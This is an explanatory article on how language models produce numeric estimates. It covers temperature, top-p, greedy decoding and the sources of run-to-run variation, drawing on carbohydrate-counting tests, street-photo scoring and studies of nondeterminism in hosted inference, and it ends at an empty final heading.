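# Getting Numeric Estimates from Language Models: Variation Between Runs, Missing Answers and the Choice of Temperature

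## How a language model produces a number, and how it fails to

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Developers also use such models to estimate quantities. A diabetes app may use one to estimate the grams of carbohydrate in a photographed meal, a forecasting tool to estimate the probability of an event, and a marking tool to give a score from 0 to 100. These are structured estimation tasks, in which the model must return a number in a fixed format so that another program can read it.

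A language model can return different numbers for the same request. In a 2026 study described in Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*, a diabetes blogger sent 13 food photographs to four commercial models, more than 500 times each, with the same prompt and the lowest randomness setting available. For a single photo of paella, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned estimates from 55 to 484 grams of carbohydrate. For a person who takes one unit of insulin for every 10 grams, the doses at those extremes differ by 42.9 units, enough to kill. An app that makes only one request shows its user one of these numbers, with no sign that the others were possible.

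An item is one question, text or image for which someone wants an estimate. A run is one independent call to the model with the same prompt, item and settings.

### From the prompt to the number

Suppose the item is a photo of a bowl of rice, and the prompt asks for its carbohydrate content in JSON, a common data format. A good reply would be {"carbs_g": 50}.

The model writes its reply one token at a time. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a group of digits, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) set out the steps in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run. The model takes in everything written so far and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative and need not add up to any fixed total. The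 softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Next, a procedure called the decoder picks one token. If it samples, it divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains that number. The decoder adds the token to the text, the model computes new logits for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the reply ends or reaches a length limit. Ordinary code called a parser then searches the reply for the number and passes it to the application.

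Most tokens in a short JSON reply are close to certain. After the opening bracket, almost nothing but the field name can follow, so chance matters mainly where the digits begin. Its effect there depends partly on how the vocabulary splits numbers. If 125 is a single token, one draw determines the estimate. If it is three tokens, the draw for the first digit can change the estimate by hundreds of grams, and the draw for the last digit by only a few.

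### What temperature changes

Temperature, written T, is a number by which the software divides every logit before applying the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is the probability of drawing it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026) explains that the name "temperature" comes from physics, where nearly the same expression gives the probability that a system is in each of its energy states, and a cold system stays close to the lowest one.

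Suppose only three tokens are possible where the number begins: 40, 50 and 60, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probability of 40 is 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.665. The same arithmetic at other temperatures gives the following.

| T | Probability of 40 | Probability of 50 | Probability of 60 | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
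| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 41.5 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 44.2 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 46.8 | 7.7 |

The odds of token i against token j are exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T), so at a given temperature they depend only on the difference between the two logits. Changing the temperature changes the odds but never the ranking of the tokens. Halving the temperature squares the odds. If the logit for 40 is 1 higher than the logit for 50, then 40 is 2.7 times as likely as 50 at T = 1 and 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5.

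Lowering the temperature reduces the standard deviation (a common measure of how widely numbers scatter around their average), as most people want it to. In the rice example, it also lowers the average, moving it towards the number with the highest logit. The formula doesn't include the true value, so this shift can make the estimates more or less accurate. Going from T = 2 to T = 0.5 moves them further from the truth if the bowl contains 60 grams, and closer if it contains 40.

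As T approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1. At exactly zero the formula would require dividing by zero, so software usually switches to greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step instead of drawing one at random. Greedy decoding can miss the mode, the most probable complete answer. Suppose the model writes its number one digit at a time, and the first digit is 4 with probability 0.55 and 5 with probability 0.45. After a 4, the next digit is 0, 2 or 5 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. After a 5, it is 0 with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding returns 40, which has probability 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22, although 50 has probability 0.45 × 0.9, or about 0.41.

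Providers often offer another setting, top-p, which removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The decoder ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the shortest list from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. In the example at T = 1, a top-p of 0.9 keeps 40 and 50, whose probabilities total 0.91, and removes 60. At T = 2 the same two tokens total only 0.81, so 60 stays in. A top-p value therefore has a different effect at each temperature, and anyone comparing temperatures should hold it fixed or turn it off.

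Unlike temperature, a random seed does not change the probabilities. It is the starting point for the deterministic algorithm that generates the "random" numbers used in sampling, so the same seed yields the same series of draws. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script in which two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small older model, sample at a temperature of 0.8 from the same seed and produce identical text. The texts match because both copies run under matched conditions and compute the same logits at each step. Users of a hosted model, which runs on a provider's machines, cannot count on that. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns in an API reference that results are not fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0.

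### When a long text comes before the number

Many current systems are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this reasoning is also a sequence of tokens, so a sampling decoder draws each token in it. In the rice example, an early draw might determine whether the model estimates the portion at 150 or 250 grams, and all the later arithmetic depends on that figure.

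Even a small chance of departing from the most probable token adds up over a long trace. If the decoder picked the most probable token 99 times out of 100, fewer than one in a hundred traces of 500 tokens would follow the most probable choice throughout (0.99 to the power of 500 is about 0.007). Most departures change only the wording, but some change the estimate. By the time the model reaches the number, the preceding text may have left only one plausible value. The final number can then have a probability near one in that run, even though other runs, with other traces, end with different numbers.

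Long replies can also be cut off before they give a number. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), a comparison of methods for improving the answers of small models, reports that up to 16% of replies on a set of mathematics problems contained no readable answer, because a cap of 1,024 tokens cut off long solutions before their last line. Methods that drew several samples and took a vote lost well under 1% of answers, since they needed only some of the samples to finish.

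Reasoning models also often prevent users from changing the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets temperature or top-p to a value other than the default. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, always reasons before it answers, and users cannot switch this off, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of its main interfaces, warns that support for settings differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error returned for a temperature of 0.1, which stated that the model accepted only the default of 1.

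### Spread, bias and non-response

The table below shows ten invented runs on the bowl of rice, which contains 60 grams of carbohydrate.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate (g) | 48 | 52 | 50 | none | 55 | 47 | 50 | none | 53 | 45 |

These answers have three problems. The eight numbers have a spread of 45 to 55 grams. Their average is 50 grams, a bias of 10 grams below the true value. Two of the ten runs gave no usable number, a non-response rate of 20%.

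Averaging a hundred estimates instead of eight would give a steadier result, but it would not reduce the bias. The average would still be close to 50, which is the wrong answer. Non-response can also distort the average, and this can't be detected from the average alone. If runs 4 and 8 had each produced a 70, the average of all ten would have been 54. Anyone who discards the empty runs and averages the rest assumes that the missing numbers would have resembled the others.

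Real data contain clear cases of bias with almost no spread. In the carbohydrate study, Diabettech photographed a cheese sandwich whose bread contained 40 grams of carbohydrate according to the packet label. Over 510 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated about 28 grams, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.3%. Every estimate was about 12 grams too low. GPT-5.4 averaged about 74 grams for the same sandwich, and its estimates also varied widely. A developer who checked only repeatability would reasonably pick Claude for this item and might never learn that its estimates were wrong.

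Repeated runs are enough to measure spread, but measuring bias also requires a true value, which many studies lack. Wang, Lane and Waki (2026), in *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, sent each of 40 meal images to two OpenAI models 60 times. They did not know the meals' true nutrient content, and they restrict their conclusions to precision, meaning spread. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) gave several models the same set of exam questions about Scrum, a project management method, five times. The total scores had standard deviations of only 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points, but the study warns against treating this consistency as correctness, because a model can make the same mistake each time. The total can also stay steady while individual answers change, if the changes cancel out.

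Non-response can result from a reply in the wrong format, a reply cut short or a refusal, among other causes, and software can easily miss it. For instance, when Claude Opus 5.5 declines a request, Anthropic's API returns the ordinary success code and records the refusal in a separate field, so a program that checks only for errors would not detect it.

### Does a lower temperature help?

The usual advice is to lower the temperature. Anthropic's reference suggests values near zero for analytical tasks, and Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, recommend zero for solving problems. They gave multiple-choice questions to nine models of the time, with ten attempts per question. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the wording of the replies varied more, but average accuracy hardly changed. In the tests with GPT-3.5, the ten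 attempts at a question tended to be all correct or all wrong at zero and mixed at higher settings, so lowering the temperature made wrong answers more consistent too. The result transfers only partly to estimation, because a multiple-choice score records whether an answer was right, not how far off it was.

A lower temperature may make numbers steadier but refusals more frequent, a claim that needs testing. The formula makes steadier numbers plausible, at least for a single token, but it does not show whether refusals would increase, because a lower temperature favours whichever reply is already most likely, whether that is a number or a refusal. High temperatures can also lose answers. Above 1, the text that Renze and Guven obtained from GPT-3.5 quickly became incoherent, and by about 1.6 its accuracy had dropped to zero.

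## Measuring how much repeated answers differ

Testing a claim about temperature, or choosing between two models, requires measuring how much repeated answers differ. The basic method is to send the same request many times and compare the numbers that come back.

### Running the test

The developer first holds constant everything that could change between runs, including the full prompt, the output format, the temperature, top-p, the length limit and the exact image file, if there is one. The model version is the hardest to hold constant, because a provider can change the model behind a name without telling users. Tan (2026), in *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to score street photographs, and the interface returned the model's name with each reply but no version number.

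Next, the developer should choose items that cover the range of difficulty the system will meet in use, from a packaged snack to a restaurant dish with hidden ingredients, because almost any model will look steady on easy photographs. Some items need a true value so that the test can also measure bias. The developer should note where each true value comes from, since a packet label is more reliable than someone's guess from the photograph.

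Each run needs a fresh session. A second request in the same conversation would include the first answer, which the model would probably repeat. Ten answers from one conversation would therefore agree more closely than answers given to ten separate users.

The developer then saves every raw reply, along with the time, the model name and any error, because a log of only the extracted numbers would show a blank without its cause. In the tests for Diabettech's *The world’s first digital endo*, an August 2026 review of an app that has chatbots suggest insulin-pump settings, Claude Opus 5 returned invalid JSON in nine of twenty conversations, usually because it left out one closing brace.

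The developer should look at the worst items before computing any summary statistics, because an average across items can hide the one item on which the model fails. The developer should then compute the statistics separately for each item. Pooling runs on a 30-gram snack with runs on a 90-gram plate of pasta would give a standard deviation of about 30 grams, even if the runs on each meal all returned the same number.

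### Four measures of spread

The standard deviation (SD) starts from each run's distance to the mean. With n runs x₁ to xₙ and mean x̄, it is

s = √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) )

The simplest measure of how much repeated answers differ is the largest answer minus the smallest. The interquartile range (IQR) is the distance between the median of the lower half of the sorted answers and the median of the upper half, so it covers roughly the middle half of the answers. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean, s / x̄, and is usually given as a percentage.

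The three meals below are invented. All have a mean of 50 grams over ten runs.

| Meal | Estimates (g) | SD | CV | IQR | Largest minus smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 46, 47, 48, 49, 50, 50, 51, 52, 53, 54 | 2.6 | 5% | 4 | 8 |
| Curry | 38, 39, 40, 41, 42, 58, 59, 60, 61, 62 | 10.6 | 21% | 20 | 24 |
| Soup | 45, 46, 46, 47, 47, 47, 48, 48, 49, 77 | 9.6 | 19% | 2 | 32 |

The curry and the soup have similar standard deviations, but their answers are distributed differently. The curry's answers form two groups, perhaps because the model sometimes assumes a larger portion, and no run came near the mean of 50. Nine of the soup's answers lie within 4 grams of each other, and one is much higher than the rest. The soup looks like the steadiest of the three meals by IQR, because that measure excludes the extremes.

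The CV allows comparison between small and large meals, but it doesn't show the spread in grams. A CV of 10% means 2 grams for a biscuit and 20 grams for a large pizza, and only the second would change an insulin dose much. The CV can also mislead when the average is near zero. If a forecasting tool's probabilities have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the CV is 50% around a forecast of 2% but about 1% around a forecast of 98%, although the two forecasts are equally close to certainty.

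The range, which is the largest answer minus the smallest, shows the worst disagreement, but it depends on only two runs and tends to grow as the developer adds more. For answers that follow a bell curve, it averages about 3.1 standard deviations in 10 runs and 6.1 in 500. In Diabettech's *Why is the cheese sandwich the downfall of AI carb counting*, a June 2026 test of a carb-counting app, five attempts at one sandwich gave answers up to 6 grams apart. Five hundred attempts would probably have given a wider range, so that figure isn't comparable with one from a longer test. A range means little without the number of runs. A plot of every run makes it easy to see what all four measures can miss.

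### How many runs it takes to see a rare answer

If a model gives a wildly wrong number in 1% of runs, the probability of seeing at least one such number in ten independent runs is only 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. In general, an answer with probability p appears at least once in n independent runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Probability of the answer in one run | 10 runs | 50 runs | 100 runs | 500 runs |
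|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 39.4% |

If a model gives a particular answer in 1% of runs, it takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. By the same arithmetic, if n runs produce no outlier, the probability of an outlier in any one run could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 50 runs without an outlier, for example, outliers could still occur in about 6% of runs.

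Whether that matters depends on how often people will use the system. Someone who photographs three meals a day makes 1,095 requests a year, so an outlier that occurs in 1% of answers would appear about eleven times.

Ordinary spread takes far fewer runs to measure. For bell-shaped answers, the standard deviation computed from 10 runs is typically off by about 24%, from 50 runs by 10% and from 500 runs by 3%. It is sensible to run every item about 50 times, then several hundred times if a single bad answer could do harm. Spread alone is a poor basis for choosing items for the longer test, because an item can look steady for 50 runs and still have a rare outlier.

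### Street's carbohydrate study

Tim Street, who writes the Diabettech blog, used enough runs in the carbohydrate study that an answer a model gives 1% of the time would very likely appear at least once. The April 2026 study compared GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 13 photographs. According to the preprint's methods, as quoted by the Hacker News commenter YeGoblynQueenne, Street sent each photograph to each model between 495 and 561 times, 26,904 queries in all, at a temperature of 0.01. The prompt came, with some changes, from iAPS, an open-source system that adjusts insulin delivery automatically.

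At that temperature, a gap of only 0.1 between two logits makes the higher token about 22,000 times as likely as the lower one, so random draws should rarely change a token, yet the answers still varied. Diabettech reports the results as CVs and as insulin swings. An insulin swing is the largest estimate minus the smallest, converted to insulin at one unit per 10 grams.

| Model | Median CV | Median insulin swing | Largest insulin swing |
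|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 0.9 units | 13.6 units |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 2.3 units | 16.6 units |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 2.9 units | 16.2 units |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 4.7 units | 42.9 units |

For half of the photographs, Claude's estimates stayed within about 9 grams of each other, but for one photograph they differed by 136 grams, which the median alone would not show. The largest difference of all was between Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the paella. Street had no true value for the paella or the other three restaurant dishes, so the study doesn't show which estimates of those dishes were closest.

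For the other nine photographs, Street worked out reference values and graded them by quality. Two values came from packet labels and three from weighed portions. Three more combined Street's estimate of the portion with published food data. The last, for a plate of churros, was a guess made purely by eye.

On the five best-documented meals, no Claude estimate would have led to a dosing error of more than 2 units. GPT-5.4 exceeded that limit in 37% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 12%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by more than 5 units in 12% of runs, an error that Street associates with severe low blood sugar. Its worst answer would have led to an overdose of 11.3 units for a meal of 34 grams, which implies an estimate of about 147 grams.

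One of those five meals was the cheese sandwich, whose carbohydrate content Claude and both Gemini models underestimated by about 12 grams. The three models came from two companies but had much the same bias, so their agreement did not mean the estimate was right. A user who followed their estimates would take about 1.2 units too little insulin each time.

The raw replies also reveal misidentified foods, which the numbers alone could not show. Gemini 3.1 Pro listed deli meat that wasn't there in 17.4% of its replies about the sandwich. Claude called a Bakewell tart a Linzer torte in all 510 runs. Street found misidentifications in 8 of the 13 photographs, though some of these mistakes were harmless for the carbohydrate count.

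Steady answers can be poor in other tasks too. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data*, Mehmood, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked six models which of two versions of a photograph had more contrast, more colour or better overall quality. They asked each question three times and compared the resulting rankings with those of 20 people. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its answers least, in under 2% of trials on every question. But on overall quality, GPT-5.2 agreed best with the human ranking (correlation 0.86), even though its answers changed in 7.6% of trials. The rankings covered only seven versions, so small differences between models mean little.

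### Confidence scores

Street's prompt also asked for a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each food. If low scores marked the bad estimates, an app could filter those out after a single request. All four models always returned a score, but the scores were only weakly related to accuracy. The correlations were −0.01 for Claude, −0.11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, −0.14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.17 for GPT-5.4. Even the strongest would account for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy (0.17 squared).

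The confidence scores also varied very little. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a confidence above 0.9 for 86% of foods. Claude's average confidence was about 0.80 whether its estimate was close, as with a bakery cookie, or 12 grams off, as with the sandwich. Claude's average error was 17.3 grams when its confidence exceeded 0.85, compared with 9.1 grams at lower confidence.

Street calls the score worse than useless based on that last comparison, but the data don't support a claim that strong. Only nine meals had a reference value, and a high score on one or two badly estimated meals could account for the whole difference. The data do support the narrower conclusion that nobody should use these scores to protect patients. Street recommends asking three to five times and looking at the spread instead. That would reveal much of the instability, but it would not have revealed the problem with Claude's sandwich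 estimate.

The reply format may also have made the confidence scores worse. In a Hacker News thread that p-e-w started, one participant pointed out that the format put the confidence score before the carbohydrate estimate and the notes after both. Unless the model reasons beforehand, the score cannot depend on an estimate the model has not yet written. A proper test of confidence scores would ask for them last.

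### Objections to the study

The study used only thirteen photographs, and running each one 500 times does not make up for the small sample, because extra runs only make the results for these meals more precise. The study shows that swings of this size occur, but a different set of photographs could easily change the medians and perhaps the order of the models.

A reader of the blog objected that Street had not compared the models with people, and that nobody can call the models unsafe without knowing whether people do better. Street replied that many studies have already shown people to be inaccurate at counting carbohydrates, but that people generally vary less. Street added that app users see one number and trust it without seeing the variation behind it. Street gives no figures to support the claim that people vary less, but the point about hidden variation doesn't depend on that claim.

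Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues (2026) compared models with clinicians in *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting*. ChatGPT came closest to the clinicians' calculations and met strict criteria for equivalence. The other three tended to give lower figures, though their average deviations stayed within clinically acceptable limits. Claude had the largest negative bias and the widest dispersion, almost the reverse of its place in Street's results. Both findings can be true, because a model may give nearly the same answer each time for a given meal and still be too high for one meal and too low for another. Even when the average deviation is acceptable, a single answer could be far off. Street returned to the human comparison in a follow-up, Diabettech's *Almost AGI?*. According to its headline, the latest models have not yet shown that they can beat people.

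Other readers complained that Street had withheld context that any person at the table would have. One said that naming the brand and the food usually produced a narrow estimate, such as 20 to 25 grams. Another always used a plate of known diameter and depth so that the model could judge the portion. Street answered that many people do send just a photograph, and that the point was to show that this isn't enough. Both suggestions sound reasonable, and could be tested by sending the same photographs repeatedly with and without the extra information. A range of 20 to 25 grams in one reply doesn't show that the estimate is consistent, since the next reply might give a different range.

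In the thread, p-e-w complained that the right answer to some photographs is "I can't tell". Others replied that the fixed JSON format left the models no way to decline. The prompt came from a working insulin system, so the study is good evidence of what such a system can return, but weaker evidence of what the same models could do with a better prompt.

### The same test on newer models

For the August review, Street ran an app's four prompts on one patient's record, Street's own, with eleven mostly newer models and up to fifty fresh conversations for each. The test cost about £150. The models read the record well, and at least 96.8% of the figures they quoted were in the file. Their recommendations were far less consistent.

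Gemini 3.6 Flash lowered the limit on active insulin in 49 of 50 conversations, so a yes-or-no tally would make it look almost perfectly repeatable. The new limit was 7 units in 27 conversations, but in others it was 4, 6 or 15. Counting a second limit that it also changed, the model produced 18 different pairs of values. GPT-5.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6 left both limits unchanged every time.

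Averages work badly when answers point in opposite directions. Llama 4 Maverick raised the midnight insulin rate in sixteen conversations and lowered it in seven. The mean change would suggest a mild tendency to raise the rate and hide that some users would be told to lower it. When the output is a decision, counts of each answer, like those Diabettech reported, are more informative than a standard deviation.

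The review also contains an error that repetition could not reveal. The app's file left out some of the patient's insulin, so a true total of about 36 units a day appeared as 20. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted the lower figure in 49 of 50 conversations.

### Why identical repeats are not enough

Andrey Seryakov, a former particle physicist at CERN, separates statistical uncertainty, which shows up when someone repeats a measurement, from systematic uncertainty, which comes from how they set it up. He once bought two rulers whose centimetres had different lengths. Measuring a cube a hundred times with one of them would give a precise result without revealing that the ruler might be wrong. To discover the problem, the experimenter has to change something that shouldn't affect the result, such as the ruler.

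Seryakov had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, choose a bet in a fixed poker hand. The first experiment used one male and one female name for the opponent. The model bet differently against the two, and Seryakov concluded that it was sexist. With ten names and 400 runs per name, the bets varied with the particular name, not with gender. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 changed which names affected the bet and in which direction. More runs with the original two names would only have made the first conclusion look more certain.

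Tan measured how large such effects can be. Gemini 2.5 Flash, at a temperature of zero, scored photographs from 0 to 10 on twelve qualities, such as how safe, lively or green a street looked. Tan then had the model score the same places again after changing one thing at a time, in two batches two months apart. The figures below are average absolute differences between two scores, in points.

| What changed | First batch | Second batch |
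|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.011 | 0.24 |
| The compression of the image file | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| The order of the twelve questions | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| The photograph, with the street unchanged | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Repeating identical calls can understate how much scores vary. In the first batch, identical calls differed by only about a hundredth of a point, but saving the image at JPEG quality 88 instead of 92, a change nobody can see, moved the scores about 47 times as far. Two different places in the same city differed by 1.19 points on average. In the second batch, recompressing the image at temperature zero changed scores nearly as much (0.54 points) as sampling the unchanged request at temperature 1 (0.67 points).

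An open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, also showed these effects. Its scores changed by 0.11 points between identical calls, 0.24 with recompression and 0.49 with a new question order. Tan found that the same order raises the scores of some photographs and lowers those of others, so using one order for all photographs wouldn't solve the problem.

Changes of this kind can also reverse a yes-or-no answer. Tan rendered each of 40 panoramas with a narrow and a wide field of view and asked the model whether anything in the street had physically changed between the two images. The model reported a change in 23 of the 40 pairs, although both images in each pair showed the same moment. When Tan sent the same image twice, the model reported no changes.

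Real users rarely send identical requests. Two people who photograph the same meal hold their phones at different angles, and apps often recompress the file before sending it. The repeat-run test should therefore include several versions of each item that differ in ways that shouldn't change the answer, such as compression, camera angle or field order, and run each version many times.

Suppose the mean estimates for three versions of the rice photograph are 46, 50 and 54 grams, and the runs within each version have a standard deviation of 1 gram. The three means have a standard deviation of 4 grams. If a user's photograph could resemble any of the three versions, the combined standard deviation is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1 grams. A developer who tested only the first version would report 46 grams, give or take 1.

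Time is one of the things to vary. When Tan sent requests from the first batch again two months later, with the same images and text, the scores differed by 0.58 points on average. On six of the twelve qualities, they had shifted in one direction, by up to 0.32 points. Tan had stored a digital fingerprint of each request and could show that the requests matched. The cause of the shift remains unknown because several Google endpoints served the model and Tan had not recorded which one handled the first batch.

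## Why answers still vary at temperature zero

Hosted models often give different answers to the same request at temperature zero, even though greedy decoding makes no random draws. Tan's identical requests at temperature zero returned slightly different scores, and Street's carbohydrate estimates varied at temperature 0.01. Much of this variation can arise before the decoder picks a token, because the logits can change slightly from run to run. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of addition, and a busy server does not always use the same order.

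### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. After each addition, the computer rounds the result to fit.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. Adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

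The same thing happens at much higher precision. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives the example of (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, which a computer evaluates as 0, while it evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. The article also reports that adding eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders, gave 102 different results, all extremely close to zero.

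Language models usually run at low numerical precision. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only two to three significant decimal digits, and a single logit depends on many sums, each of which can add rounding error. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that greedy decoding gave different outputs across 12 settings, which varied in processor type, number of processors and number of requests handled together. Using 32-bit precision greatly reduced these differences, but 32-bit numbers take up twice as much memory as BF16.

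### How other people's requests change the order

Most models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do the calculations using small programs called kernels. Kernels normally add numbers in a fixed order as long as the inputs have the same shape, so repeating a calculation gives the same result. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was exactly the same each time. This is evidence against a common explanation for varying answers, which is that a GPU does thousands of calculations at once and adds the results in whatever order they finish, so the total depends on chance.

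To save time, the server for a hosted model processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the service is. With a large batch, each GPU core can compute one request's sum from start to finish. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split a sum of 1,000 terms into four parts of 250 and add the four subtotals at the end. Splitting the sum changes the rounding, even though the terms are the same.

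A calculation is batch-invariant if the result for one request does not depend on the other requests in the batch. Most kernels are not batch-invariant. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a server that uses them can still be deterministic in a strict sense, since the same requests in the same batches would produce the same outputs. But each user controls only one of those requests and cannot know how many others will arrive at the same moment. The other requests change only the rounding, and no information passes between users' requests. The rounding can change in this way on other types of processor too.

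*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to make model servers repeatable, lists several shortcuts besides batching that can change the order of addition. A server may split a long prompt into pieces of different sizes, or reuse stored calculations from an earlier request that began with the same text. An app that sends the same long instructions with every photograph could easily trigger this reuse on some calls but not others.

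### From a rounding error to a different number

Most changes in the logits have no effect on greedy decoding, because the same token still has the highest logit. Suppose the logit for 40 is 2.00, the logit for 50 is 1.99, and rounding can move each of them by 0.01. In some runs 50 will have the higher logit, and the estimate will change from 40 to 50 grams. If the logit for 50 were 1.00, the same rounding would not change the estimate. Near-ties may be a sign of a hard item.

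Once two runs differ by one token, the model continues each from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with replies of 1,000 tokens. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

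Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found a similar pattern across many prompts. They ran 350 requests one at a time on Llama-3.1-8B, then again on a server handling a steady stream of traffic. In most cases the two outputs matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, usually almost none of their tokens matched.

These changes can also alter the final number. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems with numerical answers. Changing only the load on the server changed 33 of the answers, or 2.5%. The risk is probably higher for reasoning models, which write far more tokens before giving the number.

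A fixed seed doesn't stop answers from varying at temperature zero, because there is no random draw for the seed to control. At higher temperatures, rounding can still change which token a seeded draw selects. In the rice example at T = 1, the token 40 occupies the segment from 0 to 0.665, so a random number of 0.664 selects it. If rounding moves the segment's end to 0.663, the same random number selects 50. Hydari and Iqbal note that some providers offer a seed setting but promise only their best effort, because the systems behind it can change.

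### How often hosted models disagree with themselves

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five hosted models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two versions of Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B. On some tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15% between the best and worst of the ten runs.

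They also introduced two measures of agreement. TARr@N, the total agreement rate for raw text, is the percentage of questions on which all N replies are identical, character for character. TARa@N is the percentage on which all N replies give the same answer after a parser has extracted it, so "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as agreement. The table shows both rates over ten runs on four of the tasks. Each prompt included a few worked examples.

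| Task | GPT-4o, raw text | GPT-4o, answer | Llama-3-70B, raw text | Llama-3-70B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 46.0 | 99.6 | 64.0 | 98.4 |
| Spotting humorous edits of names | 0.0 | 95.2 | 10.8 | 94.4 |
| Professional accounting | 4.6 | 66.7 | 0.0 | 69.5 |
| College mathematics | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

On the task about names, GPT-4o never produced ten identical replies to a question, yet its ten answers agreed on 95.2% of questions. Most of that variation is harmless for an application that reads only the answer. But in college mathematics, GPT-4o's answer changed at least once on half of the questions.

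Like the range, both rates depend on the number of runs. They also don't measure how far apart the answers are, so 50 and 51 grams count as a disagreement just as 50 and 500 grams do. For numeric estimates, an agreement rate is useful alongside a standard deviation but can't replace it.

Atil and colleagues also report a much larger gap. On college mathematics, Mixtral answered 75% of questions correctly in at least one of ten runs, but only 3% correctly in all ten. The gap is the share of questions it answered correctly in some runs but not all, which should not be confused with the difference in accuracy between two runs. A model that guessed at random among four options in each run would be right at least once on 94% of questions and right all ten times on almost none. Mixtral's median accuracy was 31.5%, not far above chance, so we would expect a large gap if its answers varied at all.

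The researchers couldn't see inside the hosted services, so they could only speculate about the cause. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its output was repeatable, which fits the batching explanation. They also found that longer replies tended to agree less, and they suggest limiting reply length, although a tight limit can cut off the number.

The models in this study are now old, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current ones. But the mechanism doesn't depend on a model's age, and the 2026 studies find it in newer systems.

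### Where numerical noise has the most effect

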